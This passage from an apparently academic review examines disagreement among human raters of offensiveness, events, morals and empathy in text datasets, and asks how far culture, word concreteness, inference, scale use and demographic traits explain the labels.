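Regions still differed when Davani and colleagues controlled for how they had selected each comment, so the differences aren't an artefact of mixing the three kinds of comment. The control doesn't show whether regions differ more on religion, say, than on ordinary rudeness. Testing this would require letting the regional gap vary with the content in the analysis. The companion paper leaves the role of content to later research.

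Regions are likely to disagree about whether comments on religion or sexual orientation are offensive, because they differ so much in their concern for purity. But a region may have only three ratings of a given comment, which makes disagreement over that comment hard to confirm. Two groups of three raters will often reach opposite verdicts even if their regions hold identical views. Averages over hundreds of similar comments are much more reliable.

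Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items in the datasets they examined are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters with certain cultural values consider the item unsafe, but a label that ignores culture would probably be "safe". If that is right, regions disagree about a minority of texts, and averages over a whole dataset will understate the disagreement over those texts.

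Other datasets also suggest that a rater's traits matter mainly in combination with the text. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments and found no clear effect of any trait by itself once their model accounted for how high or low each rater scored overall. But hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Comparing only average scores would miss this kind of difference. The patterns varied considerably between the datasets they studied, so the finding about age may not hold for D3CODE.

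### Comments in English

All the comments and instructions were in English, and raters had to report high proficiency in it. In many countries, people with good English are likely to be better educated and to spend more time on international websites. They may resemble raters in other countries more than their compatriots do, in which case the study understates how much countries differ.

Language could also create differences, because insults may feel weaker in a second language and a reader may miss sarcasm or a slur. Raters can mark a comment as not understood, but only if they notice the problem. Someone who misses an insult will score the comment 0 and appear tolerant in the data.

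Weak English alone can't explain the order of the regions. In the two with the highest averages, the Arab region and Latin America, most people grow up speaking another language. If insults feel weaker in a second language, their scores would be even higher in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The two regions with the lowest averages are Oceania, where most people are native English speakers, and the Sinosphere, where few are. Language may still have contributed to the low scores from China.

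Davani and colleagues defend their use of English by arguing that companies already hire raters around the world to label English texts. The results show that such labels depend on where the raters live, but they are weaker evidence about what Egyptians or Brazilians in general find offensive.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Davani and colleagues recruited raters by country of residence, but recent immigrants may not have adopted local norms. For this reason, Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence where a dataset records it. The problem is especially serious for the Arab region, where 291 of the 516 raters lived in the UAE or Qatar, countries where most residents are foreigners. The label "Arab Culture" may therefore not fit many of the region's raters. However, foreign residents are probably not the only reason for the region's high score, because Egypt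 has few immigrants and also had one of the highest averages.

The regions also group different countries together. Four in five raters from the Indian Cultural Sphere lived in India, and Ghana and Nigeria were the only countries representing Sub-Saharan Africa. Country accounts for 2.9% of the variation and region for 0.7%, so knowing only a rater's region misses most of what their country would indicate about their general sensitivity.

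With only 21 countries, it is hard to identify which features of a culture are relevant. Raters from countries more culturally similar to the United States tended to give lower offence scores, but the relationship was significant only when China was excluded (p = .005, compared with p = .18 for all countries). Because the result depends so much on one country, it is better treated as a lead for further research.

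### Scale use

The regional averages could also reflect differences in how people use the rating scale. The data release includes a yes-or-no version of the labels that counts scores of 2 or more as offensive, so two people who find a comment equally rude would produce opposite labels if one scored it 1 and the other scored it 2.

The quality checks dealt with only part of the problem. One check used five harmless comments to remove people who call everything offensive, and another removed people who gave similar answers throughout. Neither would detect someone who ranks the comments sensibly but gives them all low scores. A habit of choosing high numbers could also create a false link between values and offence, as with trait empathy. But this habit should raise all six values, and only care and purity had significant mediating effects, so it is unlikely to fully explain that result.

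*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) separates how raters use a scale from how strongly they respond to more severe content. That distinction would help interpret these ratings. If raters in Oceania rank comments in the same order as raters in Brazil but give them lower scores, the two groups may differ in how they use the scale or in their general tolerance. If they rank the comments differently, they disagree about what is offensive, and adjusting the scale will not remove that disagreement.

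Comparisons with Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores comments for toxicity, hint that regions differ in more than the overall level of their ratings. The tool's scores correlated most closely with the majority votes of raters in Latin America and the Arab region, and least with those in the Sinosphere and Oceania. Davani and colleagues suggest that the low correlations arise partly because raters in the Sinosphere and Oceania seldom give high scores. Lower scores would not reduce a correlation by themselves, but if most majority votes in a region are 0, there is little variation for the tool's scores to correlate with.

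A future study could give every rater a few comments that nearly everyone considers mildly, moderately or extremely offensive. The scores would show how each person uses the scale. The harmless test comments can't show this because everyone who stayed in the study had called them inoffensive.

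## Why labels for events agree more than labels for morals or empathy

The crowdworkers who scored the EmpathicStories pairs agreed more on events (alpha = 0.27) than on empathy (alpha = 0.14). Manzoor and colleagues took such gaps as evidence that people agree more easily on concrete things. But their Urdu raters agreed most on empathy and least on events, so concreteness alone can't explain the differences in agreement.

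There are several possible reasons why event labels show higher agreement than labels for morals or empathy. Raters may understand abstract words differently, focus on different parts of a broad concept, or need more steps of inference to judge morality or empathy than to identify an event. The agreement scores may also differ for statistical reasons, even when raters are equally consistent. These explanations predict different exceptions, so the exceptions help show which explanations apply.

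### Do people understand abstract words differently?

If people differ more over what "empathy" means than over what "purse" means, labels that depend on the word "empathy" will vary more too. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 words, using ratings of how the words relate in meaning and scans of brain activity in response to each word. On both measures, people differed more when the words were more abstract. The words were Chinese nouns, according to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, and ranged from physical objects to terms such as "relationship" and "effect".

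People's word associations also vary less for more concrete nouns, though the relationship is modest. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, counted how many different words came to people's minds in response to each of about 3,500 English nouns. The rank correlation between this count and concreteness was −0.33 for people's first association and −0.43 for their first three together. *CONcreTEXT norms* suggests that abstract words may simply have more possible meanings, but among the nouns in Knupleš and colleagues' study, the number of dictionary senses was only weakly related to concreteness (−0.11). *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings* modelled how each of 500 Reddit users used words, based on millions of words per person. The users differed significantly, and concreteness was one of several properties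 that partly explained the differences.

Researchers also cite *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual* (Botch and Finn, 2024) in support of this view, although its title seems to contradict it. The study used brain scans of 45 people who each listened to four stories. Botch and Finn took the most concrete 30% and the most abstract 30% of the nouns and estimated the pattern of brain activity for each group in each story. They then tested whether a person's pattern in one story was more like their own patterns in the other stories than like anyone else's.

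For concrete nouns, this method identified 14% of the participants in an average brain region, or about six of the 45. For abstract nouns it identified 6.4%, or about three, and guessing would identify one. Concrete concepts are "specific to the individual" in the sense that each person responds to them in a recognisable way that persists from story to story. Responses to abstract words varied more between people, as Wang and Bi had found, but they also varied more within the same person. Botch and Finn therefore attribute the variation mainly to unstable responses and less to personal meanings.

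A rater with a personal but stable idea of empathy would give the same scores a month later, and her disagreement with others would reveal something about her. If her idea of empathy shifts from story to story, she will also disagree with herself, and her background will not predict her labels. The scans are only indirect evidence of such shifts, because the stories contained different words, which may have changed a person's response. Concrete words also tend to produce stronger brain responses, which are easier to measure consistently.

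A larger study found the opposite of Wang and Bi's result. Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, scanned people while they rated how familiar they were with nouns. In all three experiments, which had 44, 44 and 23 participants and covered 806 nouns in total, brain patterns were more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. In one network of brain regions, the correlation between a noun's concreteness and the similarity of people's responses was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The result held with controls for word length, word frequency and the age at which people learn the word. Mazurchuk and colleagues argue that abstract words draw on social and emotional experience, so their meanings need not be more personal than those of concrete words.

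In *Consensus Paper*, Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) listed greater variation between people and cultures among the known features of abstract concepts. After the 806-noun study, we can no longer safely assume this, at least for brain responses. But similar brain responses don't prove that people mean the same thing, because if all abstract nouns produced one broad pattern in everybody, responses would look alike even if people understood each noun differently.

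The word-meaning explanation has a more basic problem. Raters read the same story whether they are scoring events or empathy, so differences in how they understand its words can't easily explain why they agree more on events. The explanation has to rest on the words in the questions, and "event" is itself an abstract word. Word meaning may still contribute. Banks and colleagues describe a study in which people asked more questions and requested more clarification when a conversation turned to abstract sentences, which raters working alone can't do.

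### From a lost purse to a moral

A second explanation is that abstract labels require more steps between the text and the answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which computer systems judge how similar stories are. The contest's guidelines for raters include a very short story that shows these steps. Anna loses her purse and can't find it when she goes back over her route. Dan finds it and returns it to her.

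A rater who has to name the main event can almost copy it from the text, and only has to decide how much detail to include. In one story, for example, the event is that a woman lost her purse and a man gave it back.

Labelling Anna's emotions takes an extra step because the story doesn't mention them. The rater has to imagine what the purse contained and how it feels to lose it. One rater may think of panic during the search, another of relief at the end, and a third of embarrassment at needing help. A rater who once lost a passport abroad will probably imagine more distress than one who has only mislaid a few coins.

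To label the moral, the rater must also decide which part of the story matters most and draw a general lesson from it. A rater who focuses on Dan's act may conclude that strangers are kinder than we expect, or that we should return what we find, while one who focuses on Anna's mistake may conclude that we should look after our belongings. The text is consistent with all three lessons.

To label empathic similarity, a rater compares two stories. In another example from the guidelines, Brian loses a backpack containing important documents, searches in terror for an hour and finds it himself. To judge whether Anna and Brian would empathise with each other, a rater must infer Anna's feelings, compare them with Brian's and imagine how the two would respond to each other. A rater who pictured Anna in a panic will think them close, but one who pictured her as mainly grateful may not.

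Small differences can add up as raters move from event to emotion to moral. Suppose two raters name the same event 95% of the time, infer the same emotion in 80% of those cases, and draw the same moral in 70% of the cases where they agree on both. They would agree on all three only 53% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70).

But raters can also reach the same label through different inferences. One who imagined Anna's relief and one who imagined her gratitude may both conclude that we should return what we find. This is more likely when there are few possible answers. All seven forum members blamed the salesperson in the Scruples anecdote, perhaps for different reasons, whereas readers who write a moral in their own words can differ in many more ways. A long chain of inference therefore lowers agreement mainly when the label records the differences that arise along the way.

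The inference account predicts that raters should agree on emotions less than on events but more than on morals. The crowdworkers' alphas fit this, but the eight raters who re-rated the summaries agreed least on emotions. Low agreement also can't easily show that raters draw on personal experience at each step, because careless guessing would lower it just as much. The best evidence for the account comes from *HEART-felt Narratives*, where readers who had been through something similar reported more empathy.

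### Which parts of a story people compare

In some stories the narrator states the point, so raters have less to infer. Saldias and Roy (2020), in *Exploring aspects of similarity between spoken personal narratives*, collected 594 stories, about a minute long on average, that people had told on video about their lives and careers. They divided the stories into 10,296 clauses of three main types, following the linguist William Labov. Action clauses tell what happened. Orientation clauses give the background, such as people, place and time. Evaluation clauses express the narrator's needs and desires and the significance of the story. In one evaluation clause, the narrator urges listeners to "find something that you love to do", which is close to a stated moral.

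In one experiment, crowdworkers listened to a main story and two others, then chose which of the two was more like the main story. A text-similarity model had picked one of the two by comparing only one type of clause, and the other was picked at random.

| Type of clause on which the stories matched | Share of answers that chose the matched story |
|---|---|
| Action | 67.8% |
| Evaluation | 60.9% |
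| Orientation | 48.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. People noticed similar actions most often, but they also noticed when two narrators valued or wanted similar things. The lead of action over evaluation is uncertain because, if each percentage is based on about 60 answers, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, which is larger than the difference.

The result for orientation suggests that concreteness alone doesn't make people agree. Where a narrator grew up is a fact that needs no interpretation, yet people who heard two stories with similar backgrounds did no better than chance at picking the match. When Saldias and Roy asked people to explain why two stories were similar, background came up for only 58% of the pairs matched on it, while actions came up for 92% of the same pairs. People seem to compare what they consider the substance of a story, whether or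 not it is concrete. However, all the stories were about careers, and background might matter more in a more varied collection.

Saldias and Roy also had three crowdworkers label the type of each clause. On average, 2.29 of the three chose the same label for evaluation clauses and 2.15 for action clauses. These figures don't show that either type is much easier to recognise, so they aren't clear evidence of an exception to the event advantage. Evaluation was the most common label, at 40% of clauses compared with 27% for action, so workers were more likely to agree on it by chance. If they had labelled clauses at random in the proportions of the final labels, the averages would have been about 1.96 for evaluation and 1.77 for action, a wider gap than the one observed.

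If the inference account is right, raters should agree more on a story's moral when the narrator states it. The word-meaning account doesn't predict this, because a stated moral is just as abstract as an unstated one.

### One concept, several sides

Raters can also make the same inferences and still disagree because they judge different aspects of a concept. In a second story that the contest guidelines compare with Anna's, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming and can't find it, and Karen later finds it with a magnet and returns it. The guidelines treat this story as closer to Anna's than the one about Brian's backpack, because somebody else finds and returns the lost object in both Anna's and Alex's stories. But a rater who cares more about the long, anxious search could reasonably choose Brian's story.

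Hatzel and colleagues asked their raters to consider the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme, but deliberately didn't say how much weight to give each. So two people could agree on every fact about the three stories and still choose differently.

People can understand ordinary nouns differently too. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale. Half the participants compared animals and half compared politicians. Each person made 36 comparisons with one target, such as "penguin", and then repeated them.

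People gave the same answer on both occasions 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across targets, and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these figures can't be simple shares of matching answers. With two options, two people drawn from a large group will match at least about half the time on average, so 33% is impossible. The figures are probably some other measure of consistency and should not be compared directly with the 88%.

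The stronger evidence comes from a statistical model that Marti and colleagues used to group people with similar answers. The model allows for people answering a repeated question inconsistently, and it uses fewer groups unless the data support more. They conclude that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning in the population. The probability that two randomly chosen people shared a variant was 14 to 70% for the animals and 13 to 33% for the politicians.

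People differed more over politicians than over penguins, although both are concrete enough to see and hear. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered and that Donald Trump is rich, but they split over whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. Whether people agree therefore depends on the question as well as on what they are judging, and this is also true of stories.

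The variants may reflect which features people compare rather than different meanings. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both live in cold seas. Two people who know the same things about penguins will disagree about which animal is more similar if one thinks about anatomy and the other about habitat. Raters face the same choice in any dataset where they are asked how similar two stories are but not told in what respect.

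Raters are unlikely to notice that they understand a word differently from one another. Participants were also asked how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, and they typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. Raters who assume that everybody understands "similar" the same way have no reason to tell the dataset's makers that the question is unclear.

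Concrete events can divide raters in this way too. Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, asked people whether short events were plausible. Each event had a subject, a verb and an object, such as a cat eating a sardine or a law prohibiting discrimination. About half came from Wikipedia, and the researchers made the rest by randomly replacing two of the three words in such events. The final set has 1,733 events with an average of 8.9 ratings each. The table shows how often at least 70% of the raters gave the same verdict.

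| Events | At least 70% said plausible | At least 70% said implausible | No clear majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Wikipedia (862) | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| With two words replaced (871) | 35% | 5% | 59% |

Raters of the Wikipedia events generally reached clear majorities more often when the words were more abstract. Eichel and Schulte im Walde suggest that odd combinations of concrete words stand out because they are easy to picture, while abstract words leave room for a reading in which the event makes sense. If so, raters agreed about abstract events partly because vagueness made "plausible" an easy answer, and high agreement on an abstract label may come from leniency rather than a shared interpretation.

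Raters can also read the word "plausible" in two ways. Eichel and Schulte im Walde count eating a pebble as plausible because it could happen, even though it is unusual. A rater who takes "plausible" to mean "likely" will say no, even though the event itself is clear. The published agreement is also higher because the researchers removed raters whose answers overlapped too little with other people's. They also removed raters who rejected more than three quarters of the Wikipedia events they rated, which favours the answer "plausible".

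Ratings of concreteness itself show that an abstract word need not divide people. Knupleš and colleagues examined a collection in which about 25 people rated each of some 40,000 English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Raters agreed that "cat" is concrete, but they also agreed that "glory" is abstract. They disagreed in the middle of the scale, and in different ways:

| Word | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Average |
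|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% | 3.0 |
| Discussion | 15% | 7% | 48% | 15% | 15% | 3.1 |

Nearly two thirds of the raters placed "definition" at one end of the scale or the other. Some may have thought of a printed dictionary entry and others of the idea it expresses. Almost half placed "discussion" in the middle. The two words have nearly identical averages, so a gold label of 3 for both would hide this difference.

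Raters agree more at the ends of the scale partly because a word can average 4.9 out of 5 only if almost everyone chooses 5. But they could also have agreed in the middle by all choosing 3, and they rarely did. Borderline cases seem to divide people more than abstract ones. This affects story datasets, whose makers often select fairly similar pairs and leave out the obvious cases.

### Lopsided labels and hard cases

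The contest data show how the choice of items and the frequency of a label can lower an agreement score. Twelve experienced raters compared plot summaries of four to eight sentences, choosing which of two stories was more similar to a third. They also ticked whichever of the three aspects had contributed significantly to each decision. Hatzel and colleagues report how often raters ticked each aspect and the alpha for the ticks. The two columns in between are calculated from those figures.

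| Aspect | Ticked | Agreement expected by chance | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract theme | 98.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 0.05 |
| Course of action | 69.5% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 0.07 |
| Outcomes | 42.4% | 51.2% | 56.5% | 0.11 |

The abstract theme has by far the highest raw agreement but the lowest alpha. Raters ticked that box almost every time, so nearly all of their agreement would be expected by chance, and alpha depends on the few cases in which someone left it empty.

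In 1,000 comparisons, each rater would leave the theme box empty 14 times. An alpha of 0.05 means that both raters left it empty in only about one of those comparisons. If both had left it empty in five, alpha would have been 0.35, but raw agreement would have risen by less than one percentage point. Because four comparisons can change alpha this much, it is very weak evidence of whether people recognise the same themes.

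Lopsided use can explain the low alpha only for the theme, although Hatzel and colleagues partly attribute the low alphas in general to how often raters chose each aspect. Raters ticked the outcome in 42% of cases, which is close to an even split, yet they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The other two alphas are probably low because Hatzel and colleagues gave no rule for when a contribution was significant. They had meant the boxes mainly as a mental guide, so each rater could set a different threshold.

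Alpha for these ticks is hardly higher for the course of action than for the abstract theme. This does not contradict the higher agreement on events, because the raters were reporting what had influenced their own decision rather than labelling what happened in a story. Such a report is an abstract judgement even when the influence was an event.

The main decision had an alpha of 0.33. Two raters chose the same story in 831 of 1,237 comparisons, or 67%. To select hard cases, the researchers kept only comparisons on which two language models disagreed about which story was more similar. In an early trial without this filter, models generally did very well, so the filter removed many easy comparisons on which people would probably have agreed too. Raters also favoured the first story, choosing it about 58% of the time.

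Hatzel and colleagues estimate that each rater picked the right answer 78% of the time. That estimate depends on each comparison having a right answer, but there may not be one when a rater is torn between Brian's fear and Karen's good deed.

The selection of items could produce an event advantage on its own. For scores on a scale, if raters differ only through random error, alpha is approximately:

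α = V / (V + E)

Suppose the crowdworkers in the EmpathicStories data were equally precise about events and empathy, so that their errors had the same variance on both questions. The alphas of 0.27 for events and 0.14 for empathy would then imply that true event similarity varies more across story pairs than true empathic similarity, with about 2.3 times the variance, or 1.5 times the standard deviation. A collection of stories could easily differ that much if some pairs shared nearly the same events and others almost none, while most narrators felt moderate sympathy for each other. Anyone with the individual scores could check this, because the event scores would have about 18% more total variance than the empathy scores.

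### How far the event advantage holds

Raters tend to agree more about events than about morals or empathy in some English story datasets, but this is not a general rule. The difference is most likely to appear when the text states what happened and raters only have to identify it. It weakens when raters have to judge whether two different events are similar, as the Urdu raters did. For example, losing a purse and losing a ring can count as the same event or as different events, depending on how specifically they are described.

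The inference account and the account based on different sides of a concept explain these exceptions best. Under both, disagreement comes from what the text and the question leave open, and they can leave as much open about an event as about a moral. The evidence that abstract words mean different things to different people is mixed, and it concerns single words more than judgements about whole stories. Statistical effects can raise or lower measured agreement on events relative to other labels, so researchers need to rule them out in each dataset before interpreting a gap.

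An experiment could test whether raters agree more about events because events are concrete or because they require less inference. It would ask raters about both events and morals, some stated in the story and others left for them to infer. To state the moral of the purse story, the experiment could add a sentence in which Anna says she will always return what she finds.

| | The text gives the answer | The text leaves the answer open |
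|---|---|---|
| Event | Who found the purse? | Did Dan look inside the purse? |
| Moral | What lesson does Anna draw? | What is the moral of the story? |

If raters agree more on concrete questions, they should agree on both questions about events and disagree on both about morals. If they disagree because they have to infer the answer, the disagreement should appear in both questions in the second column and neither in the first. The study would need many such stories. Every question should have the same number of possible answers, and each answer should be correct or popular about equally often, so that uneven label frequencies could not explain the result. Telling half of the raters which part of the story to draw the moral from would also show how much of their disagreement comes from attending to different parts.

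## How well a rater's background predicts the labels

A rater's age, sex, race and education are weak predictors of how they will label a particular text. Their earlier labels are much better predictors. Demographic traits are more useful for estimating the average answer of a large group, and they seem to matter most for texts that directly concern that group. Most of the evidence comes from labels for offensive language, with much less on empathy or morals.

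### Dividing up the variation

Suppose two raters over 60 and two under 30 score how offensive two comments are, from 0 to 100.

| Rater | Age | Comment A | Comment B | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Over 60 | 68 | 44 | 56 |
| Joe | Over 60 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Kim | Under 30 | 56 | 52 | 54 |
| Lou | Under 30 | 56 | 32 | 44 |

The eight scores have an average of 50 and a variance of 100. Each score is the average plus or minus 7 points for the comment, 1 for the rater's age group, 5 for the individual rater and 5 left over. Ines's score of 68, for example, is 50 + 7 + 1 + 5 + 5. The squares of 7, 1, 5 and 5 add up to the variance (49 + 1 + 25 + 25 = 100), so the comment accounts for 49% of the variance, the age group for 1%, the individual rater for 25% and the remainder for 25%.

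The remainder combines a rater's particular reaction to a particular comment with carelessness and changes of mood, which only repeated ratings can separate. The remainder can also hide disagreement between groups. If the leftover points fell differently, both older raters could score comment A 5 points higher and comment B 5 points lower, while the younger raters did the reverse. The group averages would still be 51 and 49, but the older raters would place the two comments 24 points apart and the younger raters only 4.

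The older raters are slightly stricter on average, but concluding that a particular older rater is stricter than a particular younger one would be the ecological fallacy that Xu and Jurgens warn against. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether this fallacy matters for labelling by adding layers for demographic groups to models of individual raters. The models did not get significantly better at predicting which raters would call a comment toxic.

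### What traits explain in ten datasets

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted the same kind of regression to ten datasets, predicting each label from the rater's recorded traits and giving each text its own average. The table shows six of the ten, with the text's share calculated from the paper's figures. The last column includes lasting differences between individuals, because the regression had no separate term for them.

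| Judgement | Traits | Text | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US crowdworkers | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers from 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

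For comparison, Hu and Collier found that traits, attitudes and habits explained 72% of the variation in how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. So this kind of regression can detect a strong influence where there is one. But political attitudes are much more closely related to a vote than age or education is to a view of somebody's email.

The two rows on social acceptability show how much the share depends on the dataset. Traits explained far less for volunteers from 87 countries than for crowdworkers mostly from one country, although one would expect the volunteers to differ more by background. Many volunteers left out personal details, which may partly explain the lower share.

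### POPQUORN and the number of raters

The best-known evidence that demographic traits matter comes from POPQUORN, a dataset introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023). It has 45,000 labels from 1,484 people, sampled to match the US population in sex, age and race. Of these people, 262 each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Another 506 rated the politeness of emails, 257 rewrote emails to sound more polite, and 459 answered questions about short passages.

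Compared with Asian raters, Black raters rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive and White raters rated them 0.10 points less offensive, a gap of 0.29 points between Black and White raters. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. Results also varied with background in the reading task, which has correct answers. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, out of 1, than people whose education ended at high school.

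Pei and Jurgens also compared the ratings with earlier scores for the same comments. The average ratings of White participants correlated with those scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian participants at about 0.4. They inferred that White people had probably produced the earlier scores. But each comment had about nine raters, most of them presumably White, so the White averages would have included more people, which makes an average more stable. If a single rater correlates at 0.4 with the earlier scores and raters correlate at about 0.3 with each other, the average of six or seven raters should correlate with the earlier scores at about 0.63. The number of raters could therefore explain nearly the whole difference.

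The regression has a more serious problem. It treated the 13,036 offensiveness ratings as separate pieces of evidence about race and age, although they came from only 262 people. If one strict rater happens to be 62, her 50 high scores look like 50 observations that people in their sixties are strict. Maurer and colleagues repeated the analysis and then let each rater have a personal average. The estimates hardly changed, but their standard errors grew to about three and a half times their earlier size, and none of the effects remained significant:

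| Black raters compared with Asian raters | Estimate | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings treated as independent | 0.183 | 0.045 | <.001 |
| Each rater has a personal average | 0.187 | 0.160 | .24 |

With about 50 ratings per person, the increase in the standard error also implies that lasting differences between raters make up roughly a quarter of the variation left after accounting for the comment being rated.

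The second analysis doesn't rule out an effect of race. Its 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.50, so the true gap could be zero or larger than Pei and Jurgens thought. A study would need about six times as many raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.19 in this comparison, and more ratings from the same people would hardly help.

The results also depend on which groups are compared. Asian raters are a small group in a sample that matches the US population, so their average, and every comparison with it, is uncertain. The gap between Black and White raters is wider, at 0.29 points. If White raters outnumbered Asian raters by at least five to one, the published standard errors imply a standard error of around 0.11 for this gap, which would make it significant even after allowing for each rater's personal average. This is a rough estimate for one of many possible comparisons, but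 it suggests that the original finding about Black raters may hold after the correction, while the evidence for most of the other effects is weak.

### Traits that identify the rater

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could learn to predict individual labels from raters' demographic traits. They combined five datasets, including two of the POPQUORN tasks, with 147,297 labels in total. All the raters lived in the United States.

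| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of conversations with a chatbot | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. One received only the text. A second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a third received the text and a number identifying the rater, and a fourth received all of this information. The researchers trained each version 30 times per task and scored it on how well it predicted each rater's label.

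When the model had already seen other labels by the same raters, adding their traits improved its predictions slightly in all five tasks. Adding their ID numbers improved them much more, and adding both did no better than ID numbers alone. Neither helped with raters who were new to the model. A new rater's ID number carries no information, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older people tend to label.

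Including traits improved predictions mainly for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, so the model can learn her personal habits. Traits brought no consistent improvement for raters who shared a profile with many others.

This is the best evidence that demographic traits add little once the individual rater is known. It is weaker evidence that traits have no effect on new raters, because a model can learn a trait's effect only from raters who have it. The safety task had 104 raters, some of whom were set aside for testing. A group difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be hard to learn from so few people and would seldom change which of the five scores was most likely.

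Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that richer combinations of traits improve predictions of labels. They used at least six traits per rater, including political ideology and sexuality, and trained a model to represent raters who label alike in similar ways. Its F1 scores were 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for the better of two models without traits.

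The model without traits had to learn a separate layer for each of more than 2,000 raters, often from 20 labels or fewer. Zhang and Çöltekin reasonably suggest that this shortage of data also explains why earlier work found no benefit from traits. But their own result could come from the model using traits to identify individual raters. Six traits with five options each allow 15,625 combinations, far more than the number of raters, and their counts imply that practically every rater in the hate speech test also appeared in the training data. They did not compare giving the model traits with giving it a rater's ID number. In the toxicity data, about 890 of the 2,656 test raters were new, so scoring them separately would show whether the model had learned anything that applies beyond the raters in its training data.

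### Why averages can show what individual labels hide

The case for recording raters' traits is stronger if the aim is to estimate what a group thinks. Suppose 45% of one group would call a comment offensive, compared with 55% of another. Two people from the same group would agree 50.5% of the time and two people from different groups 49.5% of the time. Group membership would explain only 1% of the variation in answers, so it would be almost useless for predicting one person's answer. But a panel of 101 people from the first group would have a 16% chance of a majority calling the comment offensive, compared with 84% for a panel from the second group, so the two panels would usually reach opposite verdicts.

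*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) finds differences of about this size in real data from POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, D3CODE and a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement over a text. Raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63 and 71%.

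The paper treats each label as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift for the rater's group and a personal remainder. When a model predicts the average of *n* raters, its expected squared error is:

expected error = model's error + σ² / n

Here σ² is the variance of the personal remainder, which traits can't predict. Suppose σ² is 0.21 and traits reduce the model's error from 0.04 to 0.03. For one rater, the total error falls 4%, from 0.25 to 0.24. For the average of 30 raters, it falls 21%, from 0.047 to 0.037. The traits are equally informative in both cases, but the improvement is easier to see in the average.

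Nine language models then predicted the labels under three conditions: from the text alone, from the text and the rater's traits, and from both with an instruction to reason about how the rater's group might read the text.

| Information and instructions | Individual labels: balanced accuracy | Average of all raters: squared error | Average of all raters: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.587 | 0.191 | 0.434 |
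| Text and traits | 0.589 | 0.132 | 0.526 |
| Text, traits and reasoning about the group | 0.588 | 0.128 | 0.543 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive labels, so guessing would score 0.5. Traits made almost no difference to predictions for individuals, but they clearly improved the estimated average.

Much of this improvement may come from more varied predictions rather than knowledge of the raters' groups. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same answer for every rater, so the average of its yes-or-no predictions is usually 0 or 1. When the model also receives varied profiles, some of its answers change and the average moves towards the middle, where the true average often lies. This could reduce the error even if the changes are unrelated to the raters' real views. Researchers could test this by giving each rater somebody else's profile.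 If the estimates improved just as much, knowledge of the groups would not explain the improvement.

The predicted group shifts are better evidence because they indicate which groups should score higher. With reasoning, the models recovered some of the real differences between groups. They were also better than chance at identifying texts to which a group reacted unusually, but by less than four percentage points.

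### A large regional effect and a small share of variance

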